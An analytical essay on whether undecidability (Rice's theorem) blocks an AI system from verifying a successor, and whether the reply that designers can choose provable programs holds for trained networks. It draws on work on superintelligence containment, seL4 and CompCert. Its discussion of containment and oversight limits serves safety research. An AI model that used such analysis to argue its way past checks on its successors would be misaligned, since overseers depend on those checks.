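# Learned and engineered successors: does the "designers choose their programs" reply to undecidability hold for trained AI systems?

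## Undecidability, programs and training

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable when no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable. Several writers have concluded from it that an AI system that builds a successor could never verify that the successor is safe. The usual reply is that a designer doesn't need to judge every possible program, because it can choose to build one that it can prove things about. This reply fits a designer who writes the program line by line. But developers now make most AI systems by training, in which an automatic search, rather than a person, sets the system's numerical parameters, and it is much less clear how well the reply holds for these systems.

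### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. This is often easy, but a general method would be powerful. For example, a program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to a conjecture stops if and only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could predict halting could settle the conjecture without running the search.

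Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs "runs forever", so H's answer about D is wrong.

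Rice's theorem extends this result from halting to program behaviour in general. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, a program produces for each input, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

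The proof turns a supposed decider for the property into a decider for halting. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a note from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, does this for safety with a program of two lines. Suppose that a procedure `is_safe` takes the text of any program and correctly reports whether the program will ever carry out some known unsafe act. Take any program whose halting on an input *i* is in doubt, call it `program2`, let it do nothing except calculate, and write:

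```
def combined():
    program2(i)
    unsafe_function()
```

The second line runs only if the first one finishes, so `combined` is unsafe exactly when `program2` halts on *i*. Therefore, `is_safe` would solve the halting problem just by reading the text of `combined`.

The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property, not just safety. We can assume that a program that never produces an output lacks the property; if it has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead. Some other program *b* has the property, and we can replace the unsafe act with *b*. If `program2` halts, the combined program computes the same function as *b* and so has the property. If `program2` runs forever, the combined program never produces an output and so lacks it. A decider for the property would therefore again decide halting.

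### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) contrasts these with the property of having at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. That property is structural, meaning that it concerns the program's text or description. Safety is mostly semantic, since it concerns what a system does, but a structural property can guarantee a semantic one. For example, we can tell from the text alone that a program made of simple operations, with no loops, recursion or backward jumps, must halt, because it runs through its lines once and reaches the end.

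Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that an algorithm can decide a non-trivial property for all programs only if the property is at least partly structural, and that being partly structural is not enough. For example, "the text opens with a comment, and the program halts on every input" is partly structural but still undecidable, because anyone can add a comment to the top of any program without changing its behavior.

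The theorem also concerns a single procedure that must be right about all programs, so it does not rule out a proof about one particular program. CSER gives the example of a program that prints a harmless sentence and then halts. We don't need a general theory of programs to see that it will do nothing else. Strictly, undecidability does not even apply to a yes-or-no question about a single program, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a correct procedure, though we may not know which.

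For any formal system whose theorems about programs are all true and whose proofs a machine can list, there are programs that the system can prove neither to halt nor to run forever on some input. If it had a proof one way or the other for every program and input, a machine could decide halting by searching the list of proofs, which is impossible. Whether a given program is one of these exceptions depends on the program, and Rice's theorem does not settle it.

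### Checkers that may return "don't know"

A checker is a program that takes a system and either approves it or withholds approval. It is sound if it approves only systems that have the property in question, and complete if it approves every system that has it. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses the terms in this sense for AI systems. By Rice's theorem, no checker that always finishes, however long it takes, can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial semantic property of all programs. Many checkers meet one of the two requirements, including trivial ones, since a checker that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

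Useful checkers are usually sound but incomplete, so a termination checker is right whenever it reports that a program halts, but it can't recognize every program that does. Consider a loop that runs as long as two whole numbers, x and y, are both positive. On each pass, the user's input determines whether y drops by one, or x drops by one and y rises by one. Neither number falls on every pass, so neither alone shows that the loop will end. But 2x + y drops by one each time, and it cannot drop forever while x and y stay positive. A termination checker searches for a quantity of this kind. If it finds one, it returns "halts", with the quantity as its proof. If it finds none in the time available, it returns "don't know". Programmers have used such tools on Windows device drivers.

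Agarwal argues that for AI systems facing an unlimited range of inputs, no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once, though any two of these are achievable together. An example is a family of systems with a single adjustable number θ. Each system takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, otherwise 0. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 gets identical results from both, so to stay sound it must reject both, along with every other aligned system in the family. Adding more test inputs shrinks the gaps between them but doesn't eliminate them.

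This limit applies to a checker that can only try inputs. A checker that can read θ directly only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and immediate. This is easy with one parameter, but a large language model has billions.

### From arbitrary programs to superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply undecidability to AI. They model a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than the best human minds, as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine means blocking R when it would harm humans on input D and letting it run otherwise. Containment therefore needs a subroutine, Harm(R, D), that predicts harm without causing any. Their proof that no such subroutine exists uses the two-line construction again. A program called HaltHarm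 runs a Turing machine T (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) on an input I, then executes a routine that harms humans. It does harm exactly when T halts on I.

That result is about arbitrary programs, and a superintelligence would be a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two by assuming that, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and therefore run any program, and that D must include every input such a machine could receive. This has some merit, because if one fixed machine runs every program it receives and acts on the output, predicting its behavior on every input is as hard as predicting every program. But the argument requires a superintelligence that is disposed to run any program it receives and act on the output, which is a stronger condition than being able to run any program.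 CSER replied that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the program but rejected the idea. They argue that formal verification, which means proving programs correct, works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and they mention train scheduling as one use. A superintelligence, they argue, would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), have powerful sensors and take in the state of the world. They think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that no theorem supports. The choice of language also does little to determine whether a program can be proved safe, since CSER's harmless one-sentence program can be written in a Turing-complete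 language too.

Their practical conclusion, milder than their title, is that anyone who has to decide whether a machine is harmful must accept some error rate above zero, though perhaps a very small one. Even this holds only for a detector that must always give a verdict, since one that may return "don't know" can avoid false approvals altogether. They also observe that people run billions of ordinary programs without formal guarantees and with little harm. They think it is not obvious whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, partly because machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour harder to predict.

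Fox disputes the result on different grounds, arguing that containment is not a purely semantic property. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then produce harmless output. Anyone watching the tape would have the secret, although the machine computes the same function as one that never wrote it down. Fox infers that Rice's theorem cannot show containment to be undecidable. This is right, but the HaltHarm construction does not depend on Rice's theorem. Suppose a program runs T on I, using an encoding in which the secret cannot appear by accident, and then writes the secret on the tape. A leak detector could again be used to decide whether T halts on I. A limit on running time, which Fox suspects is part of properties such as being moral, has a larger effect on the result. Whether a program does harm within its first million steps on a given input is decidable, because one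 can simulate those steps in isolation and check.

The argument is still in use. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, counts undecidability among the reasons why general guarantees of alignment are unattainable in open-ended use. The paper also notes that such results describe the worst case and do not rule out restricted systems that are easier to verify.

### Systems that build their successors

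Verification matters much more when an AI system is checking its own successor. The predecessor may hand over its work and resources, after which it cannot correct a mistake. The successor may then build its own successor, which can inherit a flaw that the first check missed.

Gumbau Mezquita puts this case in terms of Rice's theorem. Let Φ be a rule that turns the text of any program x into the text of its successor, Φ(x). The step preserves safety if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe. Suppose that what Φ(x) does depends only on what x does, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose also that a program that never produces an output counts as unsafe, and that its successor does too. Then "Φ preserves safety at x" is a non-trivial semantic property of x, so no algorithm decides it for every x.

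Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That goes beyond the theorem. Suppose the safe programs are those that always halt with an even number, and Φ adds 4 to a program's output when the output is divisible by 4 and adds 1 when it is not. Φ turns a safe program that outputs 2 into an unsafe one that outputs 3, so the theorem applies. Yet a program that outputs 0 has an endless series of successors that output 4, 8, 12 and so on. Their behaviour changes at every step, but a one-line induction proves them all safe. The theorem rules out a test that works for all starting programs, but a predecessor needs a proof for only one starting program, itself.

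### How training produces a program

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Agarwal writes it f<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the list of weights. The developer first fixes the architecture, which specifies how many layers of simple units the network has, how they connect and what arithmetic each unit performs. The weights usually start at random values. A loss function L(θ) then measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. Calculus supplies the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the opposite direction to its gradient, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is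 a small step size. For example, a network with one weight w might output w times its input and have one training example, in which the input 2 should yield 6. At w = 1, the loss (2w − 6)² is 16 and its gradient is −16. A step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76, and further steps bring w closer to 3.

Training a large model repeats this step many thousands of times on successive batches of examples. When the developer stops, the weights stay fixed, and the architecture and weights together make up the finished model. This model is a program that computes its output from its input by multiplication and addition, although Agarwal notes that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, are not Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires. The developer chose the architecture and the training procedure, which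 includes the data, the loss, the exact rule for the steps, the starting point and the schedule. Nobody chose the weights one by one, and a low loss shows only that the model fits the training examples. In the one-weight network, once w has reached 3, anyone can see that the program triples every input, including inputs that were not in the training data. The weights of a learned successor, one whose behaviour comes mainly from training, are just as open to inspection, but there are billions of them, and they lack the stated reasons that accompany each part of an engineered successor, whose program someone wrote.

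## The reply that designers choose which program to build

The designed-artifact reply is that a designer can choose a program it can prove things about. This reply appears in an online argument from 2013 and in CSER's response of February 2021. Both versions are short and leave out much of what the reply needs to work.

### Steinhardt's version and CSER's

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, gave his version of this reply in the comments on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a 2013 post on the LessWrong forum by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was studying how an AI system could rewrite itself many times and still keep its goals. Steinhardt objected that programmers routinely prove facts about what programs do, even though the general problem is undecidable, and that MIRI had not explained why AI should be different.

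The commenter who defended MIRI's work was Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at Bristol University who had attended two of MIRI's workshops. Another participant calls the commenter "Benja", and the commenter mentions giving Muehlhauser an interview, which is MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013).

Steinhardt's example is a predecessor written in C. It stores a description of the world and a number called `utility`, and it chooses its actions with a routine called `chooseAction`. To build a successor, it replaces that routine with a new one, `chooseAction2`. The replacement is acceptable if, after some moment N, utility under the new routine is always higher than it would have been under the old one (utility2(n) > utility(n) for every n > N).

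No procedure can decide whether every possible replacement meets the condition. Fallenstein proved this with the same kind of self-reference Turing used in his proof about halting. A routine can make any supposed checker wrong by running the checker on itself. It then acts as the old `chooseAction`, which doesn't meet the condition, if the checker approves it, and as some routine that does meet the condition if the checker rejects it.

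Steinhardt had already conceded that the general question was probably undecidable, but he replied, "I get to choose chooseAction2". A predecessor has no reason to build a routine that consults the checker and then does the opposite. It can choose a routine from a class that a known method can handle, or require a proof with every proposed replacement. Steinhardt accepted that requiring proofs would exclude some safe routines that can't be proved safe, but he didn't think this was very restrictive.

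Fallenstein did not dispute that part, and wrote that anyone who knows Rice's theorem understands that it leaves useful classes of programs for which the question can be decided. MIRI's worry came from a different theorem and concerned successors that build further successors. So nobody in the exchange defended the step from "undecidable in general" to "unverifiable in this case". A third participant, who worked on program analysis, objected to Steinhardt's remark that undecidability hardly matters in practice. This commenter wrote that specialists run into it constantly and get around it by designing algorithms, and even whole programming languages, in which it cannot arise. The objection corrects Steinhardt's remark but supports the reply, since these specialists succeed by restricting what they build.

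CSER made the same point against Alfonseca and colleagues by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER added that programmers can write code to be more transparent and easier to verify, as many verification experts do. It also held that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That claim seems right about programs like Fallenstein's, which someone has to construct for the purpose. It is less reassuring about programs that are merely very hard to predict, because some of these are easy to write. A search for a counterexample to an open conjecture takes only a few lines, though a designer can leave it out.

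### The six premises

Neither Steinhardt nor CSER set the reply out step by step. If it is to show that a predecessor can verify a successor worth having, and that the assurance lasts, it needs six premises:

1. Rice's theorem limits only procedures that must be right about every program.
2. The predecessor chooses the successor's structure.
3. The predecessor can choose from a class of programs for which the desired property is provable.
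4. That class contains successors capable enough to be worth building.
5. Someone can write the desired property down precisely.
6. The guarantee carries over to the later generations that the successor starts.

Premise 1 is a mathematical truth. Premise 2 is Steinhardt's "I get to choose", which is easy to accept when the predecessor writes `chooseAction2` as ordinary code.

Premise 3 is trivial on its own, since the class that contains only CSER's program for printing a harmless sentence satisfies it. The reply needs a single class that satisfies both premises 3 and 4. Alfonseca and colleagues disagree with the reply on this point because they think the programs people can verify are too restricted to do a superintelligence's work. Steinhardt foresaw the objection that an AI limited to provable routines would be severely hampered. He answered that proof techniques of this kind had been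 extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems, which is an engineering claim that only engineering can confirm.

Premise 5 is easy to overlook because it is built into the examples. Steinhardt's program already contains a number called `utility`, so the condition on the successor is a formula about the program's own variables. CSER's two-line program has a known unsafe function that the checker can look for. A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour to be proved, and neither example shows how to get one for good conduct in the outside world.

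Premise 6 does not follow from the other five, because a successor may behave well in every respect its predecessor checked and still build a bad successor of its own. Fallenstein's main disagreement with Steinhardt was about this premise.

### A heater controller proved safe by finite search

Steinhardt also described a method for choosing a provable routine. It divides the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and records a transition from one piece to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The record is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every transition that can happen and may include some that never do. The result is a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, and a finite search can determine whether such a machine ever reaches a given state.

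Suppose the successor's only task is to heat a room without ever letting it reach 24 °C. Once a minute it reads the temperature and sets the heater to on or off for the next minute. The temperature can take infinitely many values, so nobody could test them all. Call the room cold below 18 °C, normal from 18 °C up to 24 °C, and hot at 24 °C or above. The designer also needs to know that the temperature never gets more than 2 degrees above where it began during a minute with the heater on, and does not rise during a minute with the heater off. It may fall by any amount in either case.

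One candidate controller turns the heater on when the room is cold and off otherwise. Its transitions are:

| Room now | Heater | Room a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| cold | on | cold or normal |
| normal | off | cold or normal |
| hot | off | cold, normal or hot |

The first row holds because a cold room is below 18 °C and so stays below 20 °C for the whole minute. The search starts from a cold room. The first row adds "normal" to the states that the room can reach. The second row leads only to cold and normal, which are already on the list, so the search ends without reaching "hot". Every real run of the controller follows transitions in the table, so no run overheats the room, however long it lasts and whatever the exact temperatures are.

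A second controller keeps the heater on for one extra minute after the room stops being cold, so that it switches less often. It is also safe, because the room is below 18 °C at its last cold reading, below 20 °C a minute later, and below 22 °C after the extra minute, when the heater goes off. But the method rejects this controller. The piece called "normal" includes every combination of a normal temperature and an earlier reading, such as a room at 23.5 °C that was cold a minute ago. The controller would heat that room for an extra minute, which could take it to 25.5 °C, so the table gains a transition from normal to hot, and the search finds a path from cold through normal to hot. A real room can't follow this path, because it can't warm from below 18 °C to 23.5 °C in one minute.

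The designer can build the first controller, or divide "normal" into three groups: rooms that were cold a minute ago and are now below 20 °C, rooms that were cold a minute ago and are now at 20 °C or above, and rooms that were not cold a minute ago. Starting from a cold room, the search now finds that the extra minute of heating happens only below 20 °C, so the second controller passes.

The rejection is compatible with the reply because a predecessor needs one good successor, not a correct verdict on every candidate. Rejecting a safe controller means more design work or less comfort, while approving an unsafe one would let the room overheat. But a controller that never turns the heater on also passes, and if no other controller did, the method would be sound but useless for heating the room. Premise 4 excludes that outcome.

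The search can also become too long. If each measured quantity is divided into three ranges, ten quantities give 59,049 combinations and a hundred give about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. Steinhardt correctly called questions about finite automata trivially decidable, but a search that is guaranteed to end may still take longer than anyone can wait. A designer therefore has to choose the pieces well and keep the controller simple enough that a small number of them suffice.

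### What verified software shows

Engineers have chosen provable programs for real systems, two of which are much larger than the heater controller. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, which means that its C code, about 8,700 lines long, behaves only as its specification describes. The proof also implies that every call to the kernel finishes.

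Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. The developers estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

The developers also changed the kernel to suit the proof. The first stage, which connected the specification to a detailed design, led to about 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the design. Roughly half of these related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. The second stage, which connected the design to the C code, uncovered 144 defects and led to 54 further changes that helped with the proof. The developers considered this freedom to rearrange the code important to their progress. Premise 2 mattered in practice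 here, since the same theorem would have been harder to prove about a kernel the team could not alter.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers still take on trust. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the system up, and the correct working of the hardware. Devices that write to memory directly must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing channels, through which a program can learn something from how long an operation takes. On some processors the developers no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies its output. Some assumption about the physical world always remains, as it does for the heater, where the proof fails if sunlight through a window can warm the room while the heater is off.

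The kernel's later history suggests that it matters which code is proved correct and which is only assumed to be. In more than 15 years of testing and use, the seL4 project has recorded no functional-correctness defect in about 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware.

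A proof about C code may not hold for the machine code that a processor runs, because the compiler that translates it can introduce errors. CompCert is a C compiler proved not to introduce such errors. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines this to mean that if the compiler produces machine code, and the source program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. The development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant that helps people write proofs and checks every step. About three quarters of those lines are the correctness proof. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, report that the development had grown to 100,000 lines and 6 person-years.

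Leroy's definition lets the compiler report an error instead of producing code, so a compiler that always fails is, in his words, "verified, although useless". CompCert relies on this when it assigns values to registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share a register. A heuristic with no correctness proof produces an assignment, a small checker that has been proved correct checks it, and compilation stops if the checker finds a conflict. Leroy chose this design because checking the result is easier than proving the heuristic correct. More generally, no checker can always decide whether a source program and its translation behave alike, so a checker for translations has to reject some correct ones. CompCert's developers accept this for the same reason as the heater's designer.

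The restrictions reduce speed somewhat. Leroy and colleagues found that, on two common processor families, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 10% slower than those compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler, at its first optimisation level, and about 20% slower than at its third. But CompCert has had remarkably few errors. In a study that the seL4 project quotes, researchers tested compilers on randomly generated C programs and found errors in the central stages of every compiler except CompCert, where they found none after about six processor-years of trying.

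Leroy's list of what must still be trusted resembles seL4's: the formal descriptions of C and of the processor's language, the stages outside the proof, the tools that turn the Coq text into a running compiler, and Coq itself. He considered the formal descriptions perhaps the most delicate, because a proof cannot establish that they match the C standard and the way programmers use it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) adds that some of the techniques CompCert uses to call outside algorithms could introduce errors.

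Nuclear engineers have gone further in restricting what they build. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes Framatome software that shuts a reactor down when something goes wrong. For the most safety-critical functions, the rules forbid programs to use recursion, in which a routine calls itself, or to claim new memory as they run. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, chosen from over 100 approved types, and a generator turns it into C code that runs straight through. A separately written checker then confirms that the code has exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram and runs each block before any block that needs its output in the same cycle. CompCert compiles the code only after this check succeeds.

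Berard and Kreckel found that CompCert was slow at handling the copying of small data structures, a common pattern in this code. The part of the compiler responsible was also not covered by the proof. They replaced it with a version they proved correct, which allows faster code and leaves less to take on trust. The trade-off between speed and provability is therefore not fixed, because a designer who controls the structure can sometimes improve both speed and assurance.

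### Predictable in principle and in practice

CSER refuted the claim that predicting what an AI system will do is computationally impossible, but conceded that such systems may still be unpredictable in practice. Programs can be very complex and have unintended consequences, which CSER called a great potential source of risk. This is a large concession, because a predecessor deciding whether to hand over its work gains little from a proof that exists but that it cannot find. It needs an analysable successor, meaning one whose structure it can use to establish the behaviour in question with the time and computation it has.

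seL4, CompCert and the reactor software are analysable, so premises 2 and 3 hold for some programs of real use. They are weaker evidence for premise 4. A kernel and a compiler do difficult jobs well, but the jobs are narrow, and none of these programs has to recognise a face or hold a conversation. Nor do proved parts necessarily make a predictable whole. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan of Atalanta warned that every component may behave exactly as proved while the system they form remains unpredictable.

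The evidence for premise 5 is limited in a similar way. People can specify a kernel because they know what each call should do, and they can specify a compiler by requiring that its output behave like its input. But a program proved to match its specification reproduces any mistakes in that specification. seL4's specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, which makes it easier to review. The developers still test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they intended.

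In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser told Fallenstein that, as he understood it, formal verification scales badly, partly because the computations become intractable and partly because people need so many hours to write a correct specification. Fallenstein expected future AI systems to cope better because they would not tire of long chains of dull intermediate steps, and because their designers could give them intuitions about code that, unlike human intuitions, translate easily into proofs.

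There is now some evidence for the first part of this. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a language model suggests proof steps, and conventional tools repair the rejected ones, rank the partial proofs and prove smaller goals. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. The person-years that seL4 and CompCert needed are therefore a poor guide to how much work a proof would take an AI predecessor. But people had already proved the benchmark's theorems, and they had designed seL4 with proof in mind. Proving these theorems is a different task from deciding what a new system should guarantee or finding a provable design for a more capable system.

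Fallenstein did not expect proofs of everything. An AI might well use machine learning to process images, for example, because experience showed that it worked, even without a full explanation of why. The AI could still prove limited theorems about that component, such as an upper bound on its running time or its correctness under assumptions that had held in a very large number of cases. Fallenstein thought this was acceptable for image processing, where the AI could recover from a mistake, but probably not for the code that checks whether future rewrites will keep the same goals.

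## What is chosen when a successor is written and when it is trained

Premise 2 of the designed-artifact reply says that the predecessor chooses the successor's structure. This is plainly true when the predecessor writes `chooseAction2` as ordinary code. A predecessor that trains its successor chooses much less, although it has a complete copy of the result once training is done. Whether this undermines the reply depends on why choosing the structure was supposed to help.

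### Four relations between a builder and a program

A builder can stand in four relations to a program, which people often run together:

- Having chosen it: the builder decided on each part for a reason and could have decided otherwise.
- Having its full text: the builder holds a description complete enough to run.
- Understanding it: the builder can explain, far more briefly than the text does, how the program produces its behaviour, and the explanation gives correct predictions for new inputs.
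- Being able to prove things about it: the builder can derive a stated property from the text at a cost it can afford.

Someone who writes engineered code usually has all four. For example, a routine can sort a list by taking one number at a time and inserting it in the right place among those already sorted. The programmer chose the loop, has the code, and can explain that after each pass the numbers handled so far are in order. That explanation is also the core of a proof, by induction, that the routine sorts lists of every length. Proofs about larger programs take much more work, and seL4's took 20 person-years, but seL4's developers also started with a reason for each part.

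Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* imagines someone who needs a sorting program that never fails, knows no sorting algorithm, and decides to train a network instead. The task suits training, since this person knows exactly what a sorted list is and can generate unlimited examples. But even if the network passes every test, the tests included a longest list and a largest number, and the results don't show what happens beyond them. The trainer has the program's full text, including every weight, but chose only the process that produced it. To trust the network, Flint would go through it layer by layer, write down in rough code what each piece seemed to do, and then try to verify that code, working out after training what the programmer who wrote the insertion routine knew from the beginning.

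AI companies describe their own products in similar terms. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contrasts trained systems with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) try to explain why having the text helps so little. Fewer than 100 lines of well-understood code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the network's knowledge can't be compressed into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows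 three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for the board game Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expect any short list to leave out a lot that matters. Much of what a network learns about the world is also hard to compress. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but these facts don't follow from a general rule.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short and complete account of a large network. But a predecessor may not need a complete one. If a Go program only ever selects from a list of legal moves, we could prove that it never makes an illegal move even if we don't know how it evaluates positions.

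Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes the stronger claim that not even a superintelligence could construct a tractable theory of a large network. The theory would be a catalogue of weights, usable only by running the network. Worden compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If 120 test multiplications come out right, we still know nothing about the others.

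I don't think the comparison supports the claim. Anyone with a second, trusted multiplier could have a computer check the whole table. A table for all pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and any table small enough to store is small enough to read through once. A network is harder to check because it has vastly more possible inputs than weights, and each weight can affect the output for a great many inputs, so reading every weight once does not establish what the network does. The list of weights also need not be the shortest theory available. The machine code of the insertion routine is also a long list of numbers, and it has a short theory. Lillicrap and Kording are more careful, allowing that someone may one day find a compact way to describe trained networks, or prove that none exists.

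### Do people already understand networks?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the idea that networks are mysterious. They argue that because people designed and built networks, experts know their mechanism, what they are for and what function they are trained to approximate. They also argue that nobody can fully predict how any computational system will behave, including pendulums and databases, so unpredictability doesn't show that experts lack understanding.

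The blogger kripken (2026) answered Guest and colleagues with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the machinery that runs the algorithm. Kripken argues that they are right about the task and the machinery, but that researchers mostly don't know the algorithms. A chess player who knows that an engine looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four, but knowing that the engine plays chess and runs on a processor doesn't help. Someone who trains a network on chess games doesn't decide whether it will memorise positions or calculate moves, or how far ahead it will calculate, and can only find out by investigating the network.

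The two sides partly mean different things by "understand", as kripken acknowledges. For a predecessor, understanding is useful if it supports conclusions about what the successor will do. Knowing the arithmetic and the training objective supports few such conclusions.

### Verifying a program after it is finished

If authors acquire their reasons by writing, perhaps nobody can acquire them later. The LessWrong user rwallace makes this argument in *Design, Implement and Verify*, posted in or about 2022. rwallace begins with the designed-artifact reply and bases it on how programmers work. They design, implement and verify a program at the same time, developing the code along with their understanding of why it works and, preferably, automatic checks for some kinds of error.

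rwallace then uses this against training. AI is software, so the same rule should apply, and a developer who runs an opaque optimisation process, such as training one enormous network, and only then tries to verify the result has broken the rule. On verifying an arbitrarily complex, opaque product afterwards, rwallace's verdict is "You can't." The organisers of a prize competition in AI alignment had suggested that developers might need to "open up the black box" and make the training loss depend on a model's structure as well as its behaviour. rwallace agreed but thought this an understatement, because developers should be working out how to see into the box while they build it.

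Commenters raised several objections to the argument. One wrote that a verifier allowed to answer "I don't know" could be good enough if it gave that answer only for contrived programs, and that large networks are not arbitrary programs because they have "all sorts of structure to use". Another comment noted that researchers have taken apart and understood many kinds of malware, which they did not write.

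The malware example shows that people can understand a program without having chosen any of it, so "You can't" is too strong. Malware is still an easier case than a trained network, because people wrote it for a purpose and the analysts are recovering those people's reasons. The analysts' task is also easier because they mostly want to find something the program does, such as sending passwords to a stranger, and one clear instance is enough. A predecessor wants to show that its successor never does certain things, which requires an argument that covers every input.

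The hope that a verifier would fail only on contrived programs is also unproven. In Agarwal's example of systems with one adjustable number, a checker that could only try inputs had to reject every aligned system, though none of them was contrived. Structure may well make verification possible, as it did there for a checker that could read the number, but only if the verifier can use it. Whether having structure exempts trained networks from Rice's theorem is a separate question.

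rwallace answered that AI is no easier to build than a compiler or a search engine, so methods that fail for those will fail for AI too. The list of failing methods included verifying an inscrutable product afterwards and using brute-force search to create the product. A commenter replied that such methods do sometimes work, and that being less likely to work is different from not working. On brute-force search the commenter has turned out to be right, since training now produces the most capable AI systems. What survives of rwallace's argument is a claim about cost: working out the reasons while building a program is usually much cheaper than recovering them from the finished product.

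### Six hard cases

Six kinds of program are evidence against the view that a program's origin determines whether anyone can verify it. If that view were right, written programs would be verifiable and automatically produced ones would not. The table leaves out whether anyone has the program's full text, because somebody does in each case.

| Program | Did a person choose each part? | Does anyone understand it? | Can anyone prove useful things about it? |
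|---|---|---|---|
| old code whose authors have left | yes, long ago | no | sometimes |
| output of an optimising compiler | no | seldom in detail | yes, if the compiler has a proof |
| a fitted curve with two parameters | only its form | yes | yes |
| a hand-written chess program | yes | yes, though not move by move | yes, for some properties |
| code written by a trained model | no | often | as for other code |
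| a trained model inside written scaffolding | only the scaffolding | only the scaffolding | yes, for what the scaffolding enforces |

The owner of old code can be in almost the same position as the trainer of a network. Flint describes how this happens even while the original programmers are still around. They keep adding code without reorganising it into pieces that have simple descriptions, forget how the details work, start to misuse them, and end up making changes by trial and error. An automatic tool such as a termination checker may still prove something about such code, because it works from the text and doesn't need the programmers' memories.

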